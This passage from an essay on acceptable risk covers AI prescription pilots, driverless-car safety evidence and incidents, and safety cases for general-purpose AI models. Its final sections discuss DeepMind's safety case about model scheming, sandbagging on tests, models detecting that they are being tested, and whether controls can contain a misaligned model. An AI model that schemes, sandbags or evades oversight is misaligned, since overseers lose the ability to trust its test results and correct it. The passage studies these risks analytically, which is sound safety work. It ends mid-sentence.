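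Nolla's pilot follows the same pattern as Doctronic's, but with smaller numbers. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that none of the first 100 patients will get a prescription until a doctor has checked it. Another 400 will get theirs before any check, and a doctor will look through those prescriptions every week. After that, a doctor will check at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month. If reviewers find no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent after 100 cases, or 0.6 per cent after 500.

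Weaker limits are easier to defend here because Nolla may prescribe only eight topical treatments, such as creams and gels, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But unlike a renewal, a new prescription requires a diagnosis. The worse error may be treating another skin disease as acne, which the patient might not discover for months.

The state has also changed how it works with doctors. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. HealthDay reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list after the board's protest.

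August AI's renewals closely resemble Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. Doctors at first review renewals before they reach the patient, and later review them afterward. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human review. If regulators first stated the highest rate of serious errors they would accept, the evaluators could work out how many cases each phase needs. For example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 renewals without a serious error, more than twice as many as in Doctronic's first two phases.

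## Driverless cars: comparing a machine with a human driver

American drivers kill someone roughly once every 90 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is no deadlier takes far more evidence than the few thousand cases that might be enough for prescription renewals. But driverless cars can be compared with a long public record of how often human drivers cause harm, while most medical AI has no such record for people doing the same job.

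Under the simplest criterion, a driverless car is acceptable if it causes less harm per mile than human drivers do. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a 2017 German government report proposed this criterion along with other ethical restrictions, but that the car industry usually picks out only the risk balance.

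### The case against waiting

Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the US. If manufacturers hold back a car that is slightly safer than human drivers until it is nearly perfect, people will die in crashes that it would have prevented.

Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving, and human drivers would kill 4,000 people a year in that tenth. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 400 lives a year, so waiting ten years for a much better car would lead to 4,000 more deaths. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled this choice under several assumptions and found that deploying early prevented more harm.

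The argument for early release is good if the early car is actually safer and releasing it does not delay the better car. A car that was 10 per cent more dangerous would cause 4,000 more deaths over the same ten years, and a difference that small is very hard to detect. Experience on real roads may speed up the better car's development, but a bad accident could set a company back for years.

### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

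ISO 26262, a standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", a definition that does not mention human drivers. Koopman and Widen explain that engineers usually list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until it is no longer unreasonable, without having to add up the risks. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that work as designed but have inadequate sensors or specifications. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, addresses total risk but lets whoever writes the safety case decide what level is acceptable.

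The criterion of absence of unreasonable risk can rule out a particular behaviour however safe the car is on average. It is vague, though, because it contains no number and the company is the first to judge whether a risk is unreasonable. Waymo names this criterion as the goal of its safety case, but according to Koopman and Widen, both Waymo and its former rival Cruise mainly promoted the comparison with human drivers in public.

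Britain has chosen a stricter comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that this is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired or distracted.

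Some invented figures show how much higher it could be. Suppose drunk or distracted drivers do 5 per cent of the driving and have 40 of every 100 serious crashes. The other drivers have 60 crashes in 95 per cent of the miles. Over the full distance, they would have

60 / 0.95 ≈ 63

A driverless car that had 80 crashes over that distance would crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober, attentive one. Switching from driving to riding in it would raise the attentive driver's risk of a crash by about a quarter and cut a drunk driver's by nine-tenths.

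A careful driver's crash rate is much harder to measure than an average driver's. Police can count crashes that involve alcohol, but hardly anyone counts the miles people drive drunk, so Waymo says it cannot produce a comparable crash rate for unimpaired drivers. Instead, it compares how well its software avoids collisions with how well a model of an unimpaired driver who is always looking at the danger avoids them.

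The British government published a draft of the detailed standard, the Statement of Safety Principles, on 17 June 2026. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the draft's ten principles, which include obeying traffic law, interacting safely with emergency services and operating only within the vehicle's design limits. Another is to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Where a company relies on comparisons with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances and represent Great Britain well enough, so a company could not rely on its American figures alone.

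The draft describes behaviour without setting numerical targets, a choice the industry association techUK supports in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. As of October, the Department for Transport still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect. The Secretary of State will then use it to decide which vehicles to authorise and to assess the fleet's performance every year, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*.

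Some services can start earlier. In April, the government laid regulations for automated passenger service permits (Department for Transport, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026). Applications then opened for a pilot scheme, and the first journeys are expected later in 2026 (Business Motoring, *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations*, 2026). Wider deployment should follow from 2027 (Mondaq, *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

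### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule from the Utah pilot gives the distance that a fleet must cover without a death for 95 per cent confidence:

n ≈ 3 / (1.1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

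Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which they put at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

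A death does not end the test, but it makes it longer:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The shortest version of the test requires 275 million miles without a death, and even a good car could easily fail it. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a car twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance. A car ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. If the car's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, the company would need about 11 billion miles for a good chance of proving that it was lower at all.

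These distances also apply only if the car stays the same. Companies update their software every few weeks or months, so no single version will drive 275 million miles before it is replaced. Companies therefore have to rely on simulation, tests of particular situations and data on injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

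| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
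| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.)

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people do not report all their crashes to the police, the researchers also raise the human figure for injuries, assuming that 32 per cent are missing from the records. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

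The two crash rates must also be in the same units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company knows only its own miles, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing Waymo's rate with the number of crashes per mile for human drivers would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

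Chance cannot explain the main result. With 3 serious crashes, the true expected number is unlikely to be above 9, still about 85 per cent below the human figure of 58. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if it can get the police report, so the count might omit a few unresolved cases, but it would have to omit about 55 to close the gap.

The comparison is with the average driver, a category that includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor safety equipment. To partly address this, Waymo points to a study of insurance claims that it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars. Vehicle age is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the study doesn't isolate careful drivers. Waymo's figures for human drivers also don't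 adjust for the time of day.

Koopman and Widen, who have no stake in Waymo's figures, object to using a risk balance as the only criterion, partly because a fair human baseline is so hard to find. They also describe harm that would not appear in these figures. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody could show that any had led to an injury, but a delay to a fire engine does not count as a crash if the robotaxi touches nothing. Waymo's figures also exclude crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, as do police data on human drivers.

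Waymo's record provides very little evidence about deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation applies only if nobody has died. People have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and doesn't report deaths separately. If all 3 of its serious crashes had been fatal, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If only one had been fatal, the upper limit would be about 1.7. Both limits are above the national rate of 1.1, which is an imperfect comparison because it includes country roads and freeways.

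It would still be surprising if a car that prevents so many serious injuries caused more deaths than human drivers do. Speeding, drink and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and Waymo's design should remove them. This inference is reasonable and may well be right, but a rare software fault that was usually fatal could increase deaths even while serious injuries fell.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds in its report of 2019:

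| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded a warning and began to slow down |

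The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded for her, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. After the delay, the car would brake hard if it could still avoid a collision. Otherwise, it would slow gently and leave the emergency to the safety driver. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39. By a simple calculation, firm braking from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 15 miles per hour. Uber had also switched off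 the Volvo's own emergency braking system whenever its software was driving.

The safety driver was therefore the main safeguard, and she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This may be the kind of outcome doctors have in mind when they fear becoming a "liability sink" for medical AI.

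### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but also hit her before stopping. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, working for a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate, found that the software had lost track of her and had misread the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after a side impact if they could. Pulling over is usually safer, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

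Koopman and Widen argue that moving the car without first locating the injured person was a serious failure, whoever hit her first. Cruise's defenders could say that a reckless human had caused the accident, and the company tried to present it as a freak event. An assessment based on the causes of collisions could miss that failure, since the worst of the taxi's behaviour came after the collision.

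The next day, Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials. They played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging, and because of connection problems, some officials may not have seen that part. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

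Cruise's omission matters beyond Cruise because regulators learn about most robotaxi crashes from reports that the companies write, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers starts from the same kind of report. NHTSA can investigate and punish a company that leaves something out only after it learns of the omission.

### The cars that passed school buses

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses but drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, traces this to an update.

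Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. As with the Therac-25 and the Nimrod, no part had broken. The fault came from two sensible features working badly together, and the update had put it in 3,067 cars.

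In October, Waymo's engineers found why its cars were passing school buses illegally, and by 17 November they had updated every car. The company's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a formal recall. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

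But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said the update was in place. The district had documented 19 in all, including one in which the car drove past while a student "was still in the road", according to a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving or leaving.

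In an incident on 12 January 2026, by contrast, the software stopped the car correctly, but a remote human assistant made a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

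Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Austin's schools have reported thousands of violations in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's cars might well commit fewer violations per stopped bus than human drivers do, but nobody can tell from these totals because they do not include how many stopped buses each group met.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it was investigating whether the recall had worked, since most of the known incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations that nobody notices don't lead to citations.

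None of these incidents injured anyone, so all of them could happen again without changing Waymo's crash statistics. Those statistics also combine every version of the software. A fault introduced by one release in August 2025 would be hard to see in a total that goes back years, even if it caused injuries.

Waymo restricted its freeway driving in 2026 after its cars had similar trouble in construction zones, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the US and announced another recall, for cars that might enter closed lanes, before it had finished a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports no collisions or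 injuries from those events. The comparison with human drivers does not cover them either, because it includes only ordinary streets.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen think that cases like these call for a new definition of safety. They propose that a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A constraint is any limit, on risk or on something else, that the people affected require. One constraint can be that total risk must be lower than with human drivers, but doing well on that one cannot make up for failing another.

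They ask readers to imagine cars that halve the number of deaths on the roads but kill twice as many pedestrians. If human drivers kill 100 people, of whom 15 are pedestrians, the change would be:

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 85 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The total has halved, but people who may never ride in these cars now face twice the risk so that passengers can be safer. Like the patients in group B of the imaginary ward program, they are worse off under a change that benefits others.

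A second kind of constraint concerns how the car behaves. NHTSA had one manufacturer recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen think that even if a study found that rolling stops prevent some rear-end collisions, the public would still regard the car as unreasonably risky, because a company had programmed it to break the law. A human driver who ran someone over at a stop sign would not be excused in court for having driven 20 years without an accident, and it is hard to see why its fleet's average safety record should excuse a company.

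Koopman and Widen also remove the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A pilot is responsible for keeping an aircraft out of weather it cannot handle, but a driverless car has to detect for itself when it has left the conditions its designers planned for, and respond reasonably. A safety case that covers only those conditions would leave out the situations in which the car is most likely to need help.

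One objection is that constraints can delay a net benefit. In the table, each year that the pedestrian constraint keeps the cars off the road results in 50 more deaths overall. The 65 people in vehicles who would have lived matter as much as the 15 extra pedestrians who would have died, even though nobody will ever know who the 65 were. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce net safety.

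The strength of the reply depends on the constraint. Waiting for a school bus delays a passenger by a minute, and a company that can't make its cars wait has little reason to complain about lives lost while they are kept off the road. For the pedestrian problem, a regulator could allow the cars only on roads with few pedestrians until the cars got better at detecting them, which would still save many of the 65. The reply is strongest against a constraint that no company can show it has met, such as proof that no neighbourhood is worse off, because that could keep a safer car off the road forever.

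The proposal also leaves largely unclear who may set constraints. Koopman and Widen refer to "stakeholders", but these could include a rival taxi firm as well as a fire brigade, and their demands may conflict, so somebody has to decide whose demands count. Britain's draft principles are one answer, because they combine a comparison with human drivers, rules of conduct and protection for groups, and Parliament has to approve them.

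Waymo's figures so far differ from those in the table. Its cars injure far fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers would, so on ordinary streets the company has not made its passengers safer by endangering other road users. The figures don't separate out emergency crews or poorer districts. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. It is also one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls, so the number alone does not show that robotaxis behave worse there.

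Crash statistics also cannot settle whether a car was careful enough. A car may brake faster than any person could and still have been going too fast for the street. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby.

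### Driving and medicine

Safety engineers can measure a driver's results more easily than a doctor's. A crash is usually obvious, and the police have recorded crashes for decades, but when the AI Clinician and a doctor disagree about a dose, the records contain only what happened after the doctor's choice. Both fields must also choose which human to use as the baseline. A hospital can sometimes use the staff a program would replace, but a robotaxi company does not know whether its passenger would otherwise have driven sober, driven drunk or taken the bus. Koopman and Widen warn that even if robotaxis drive as well as people do, they could lower safety by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

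Consent also works differently for driverless cars. A patient who uses Doctronic chooses the service, bears most of the risk and gets the benefit. A robotaxi passenger also chooses the service, but the pedestrians and cyclists along the route do not, and they have no practical way to opt out. Individual consent therefore cannot justify the risk to them, just as it could not justify the ward program that ranks patients. HSE's limits on risk to the public also suit pedestrians better than patients.

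Exposure is far larger in driving than in medicine. Waymo's fleet has covered hundreds of millions of miles, while the IDx-DR trial and the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot have about a thousand patients each. But harms are far rarer per mile than per patient, so the larger number does not always give a clearer answer. Waymo has better evidence on serious injuries than almost any medical AI, but its evidence on deaths is about as inconclusive as Doctronic's would be if those two phases recorded no harms.

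The last difference is that a car can usually pull over and wait, a fallback that an infusion pump often lacks, though stopping is not always safe. The Cruise taxi did its worst damage while pulling over, and other robotaxis have blocked fire engines by stopping in a lane when their software could not determine what to do. In San Francisco, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and a group of robotaxis stopped on a street some distance away. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen in an earthquake, when many cars might lose their connection at once and ambulances would need the same roads.

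## General-purpose AI models: safety cases without a fixed use

The engineers of a driverless car know that their software will drive, so they can list the ways the car could hurt people. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot start from such a list, because the same model may write both a birthday poem and a hospital discharge letter. A missing line matters little in the poem, but in the letter it may leave the family doctor unaware that the hospital stopped a blood thinner, and the doctor may prescribe it again.

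ISO 14971 begins with the intended use because every later step depends on it. Until someone specifies a use, nobody can identify the hazardous situations patients might face or estimate how often they would arise and how severe the resulting harm would be.

Analysing every possible use of a general-purpose model in advance would be difficult. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how hard this is even for an electric motor. ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a part before they know which vehicle will contain it, but they have to consider every possible arrangement. A flat motor, for example, might drive each wheel separately or sit on the rear axle. One of the three had advised on such a motor, and they write that handling this variety is more complex than analysing one real design. A language model would be harder to analyse this way because people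 keep finding new uses for it, whereas a motor has only a few possible arrangements.

### What a model can do, and what a product does

Before release, developers mostly assess what a model can do, regardless of who will use it. McDermid and colleagues call this upstream safety. For example, an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework set thresholds for four abilities: acquiring resources to run more copies of the model, helping people make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

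Downstream safety is the older discipline of working out how a particular product could hurt people in a particular place. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail resident. For the same robot in a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

In safety engineering, a model's dangerous ability is not itself a hazard, because the harm depends on how the ability is used. A model that can acquire computing power might use it to search for signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats. McDermid and colleagues compare such abilities to what aviation engineers call particular risks, which are failures with far-reaching effects, such as an engine burst that cuts the fuel and hydraulic lines.

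Test results are also hard to interpret when a model has no fixed use. Attempts to make a model break its own rules may succeed tens of percent of the time, while safety engineers often aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours. These rates are hard to compare because a broken rule may matter far more in a program that advises patients than in one that plans staff rotas.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a different criticism of safety cases for the most capable models. In most of them, developers argue that a model is safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing dangerous. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

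### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time, could not cause severe harm through scheming when used internally.

The argument has two premises. To cause severe harm (H), a misaligned model would need both stealth (S) equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation (A), such as whether people are testing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. In symbols:

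H requires S and A

Not S, or not A

Therefore, not H

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so DeepMind does not have to show that the model's goals are good, which nobody knows how to prove.

The first premise rests largely on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to succeed. The second premise rests on tests in which the model attempted tasks chosen as proxies for real sabotage.

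### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using Assurance 2.0, which involves deliberately searching for defeaters. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months. To counter confirmation bias, they followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was not safe.

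The reviewers found little support for the comparison with employees beyond a short paragraph, and there are historical counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Ordinary controls failed to prevent enormous losses even though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers' other example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker. It cost more than $460 million, which is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

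Both accidents are relevant to DeepMind's top claim, although DeepMind could object that neither involved scheming. The claim in its diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded this broadly on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm in any case. The CrowdStrike outage is a fair challenge to that assumption.

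On the second premise, the question is how much a failed test reveals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without a dangerous ability would fail the tests 95 per cent of the time. A model with the ability might still fail 60 per cent of the time, because the tasks differ from real work or because it performs below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the ability was absent should, after seeing the model fail, be

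0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent

confident. If a capable model would fail only 5 per cent of the time, the same result would justify 95 per cent. The reviewers published no such figures, because the inputs would have been too subjective. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

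They also compared the safety case with what engineers in aviation or nuclear power would expect:

| Expected | In DeepMind's published case |
|---|---|
| A definition of the system | Unclear whether it covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards, and whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| A risk target | No threshold for "severe harm" and no figure for how unlikely it must be |
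| A hazard analysis | Three scenarios of sabotage in prose, without a structured rating of severity or probability |
| A summary of residual risk | DeepMind lists doubts about its own argument, but does not estimate the risk they leave or explain why it is acceptable |
| A plan to keep the case valid | It covers "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable condition that would end it |

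The missing plan matters more for a model than for most machines, because manufacturers don't usually try to change the properties their safety cases rely on. Situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what other people know all help an AI agent do useful work, so DeepMind was trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on.

The review also has limits. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a decision. The company may also have hazard logs and system models that it did not publish. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the main text of the review contains no reply from the company. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument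 and its tests, and attribute the gaps to the state of the whole field.

### Limits on ability and limits on risk

AI companies' safety policies aim to keep risks "at an acceptable level", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies did not seem to state what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Most had set capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model has a specified dangerous capability. A risk threshold instead limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

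Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. An invented example shows how. A regulator decides that releasing a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. Analysts estimate that 50 criminal groups would attempt one, and that a model with a certain level of hacking ability would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000:

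50 × 0.01 = 0.5 percentage points

This is five times the limit, but safeguards that stop nine groups in ten would reduce it to 0.05. The regulator can now require those safeguards for any model that reaches that level of ability.

Testers can measure hacking ability reasonably well, but nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 change in a criminal group's chance of success. If the true change were 1 in 1,000, the risk would be five times the limit even with the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also worry that a strict risk limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

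Setting a capability threshold requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, but the threshold leaves that judgment implicit. It also does not account for exposure, since a model has the same capabilities whether 100 researchers or 100 million people can use it.

OpenAI has favoured limits on capability. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory "capability-based" national rules. In December, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that shared standards should limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that companies should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests.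 OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It is also a less direct measure of danger than a hacking test, because predicting text well is not in itself dangerous.

### Who may set the limit

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers should not decide how much risk society bears. They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, and elected bodies and regulators should decide how much to accept.

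They also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". DeepMind's framework describes a target "set based on a safety case", but a safety case should show that a system meets an existing target. Industrial standards set exact targets. At the strictest of four levels, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. A promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" includes no comparable target for an assessor to check.

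Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military systems, think nobody can usefully assess a model's safety apart from a specific use. That seems too strong. If a model can help someone make a weapon, no hospital or car company will discover this by assessing its own product, so somebody has to test the model itself. Their point about who has the authority to set risk thresholds is harder to answer, and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

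DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that, until society does, the company must state what it has assumed. A company that uses or releases a model has already accepted some risk on other people's behalf, whether or not it quantifies that risk. OpenAI also says that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

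### Misalignment as a residual risk

DeepMind's argument no longer holds once a model has both stealth and awareness. The developer would then have to show that its controls can contain the model, or that the model's goals can be trusted.

Van Lier and colleagues argue that no developer can completely align a system's goals with human values, because people disagree about which values to choose and who may choose them, values change, and nobody can write down every exception. They therefore treat the remaining misalignment as a residual risk and judge it by the three conditions described earlier.

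The risk must be limited. It depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, what resources the system has, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A fairly frequent error may be tolerable if people can easily repair it, but low likelihood alone does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable.

The risk must also be justified to the people who bear it, who need protection or redress. Public acceptance is not enough. People may accept a technology because they lack information or a real alternative.

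Finally, the judgement must stay open to change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that now burns children in hotter weather, although its design has not changed. They propose introducing robots in stages, first checking what a robot can do and where it belongs. The robot would then learn in public settings, and only later in private homes. At each stage, people could adapt the plan or stop.

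This approach is sensible for a household robot, whose wheels and grippers limit what it can do. A language model with internet access has no such physical limits, so its developer has to set limits through the permissions it grants the model. Van Lier and colleagues also set aside systems that choose their own final goals, which is close to what people fear from scheming. A staged introduction works only if early behaviour predicts later behaviour, and early behaviour is weaker evidence when a model can detect that people are testing it.

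### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would move the safety argument much earlier. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

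The proposal followed several incidents:

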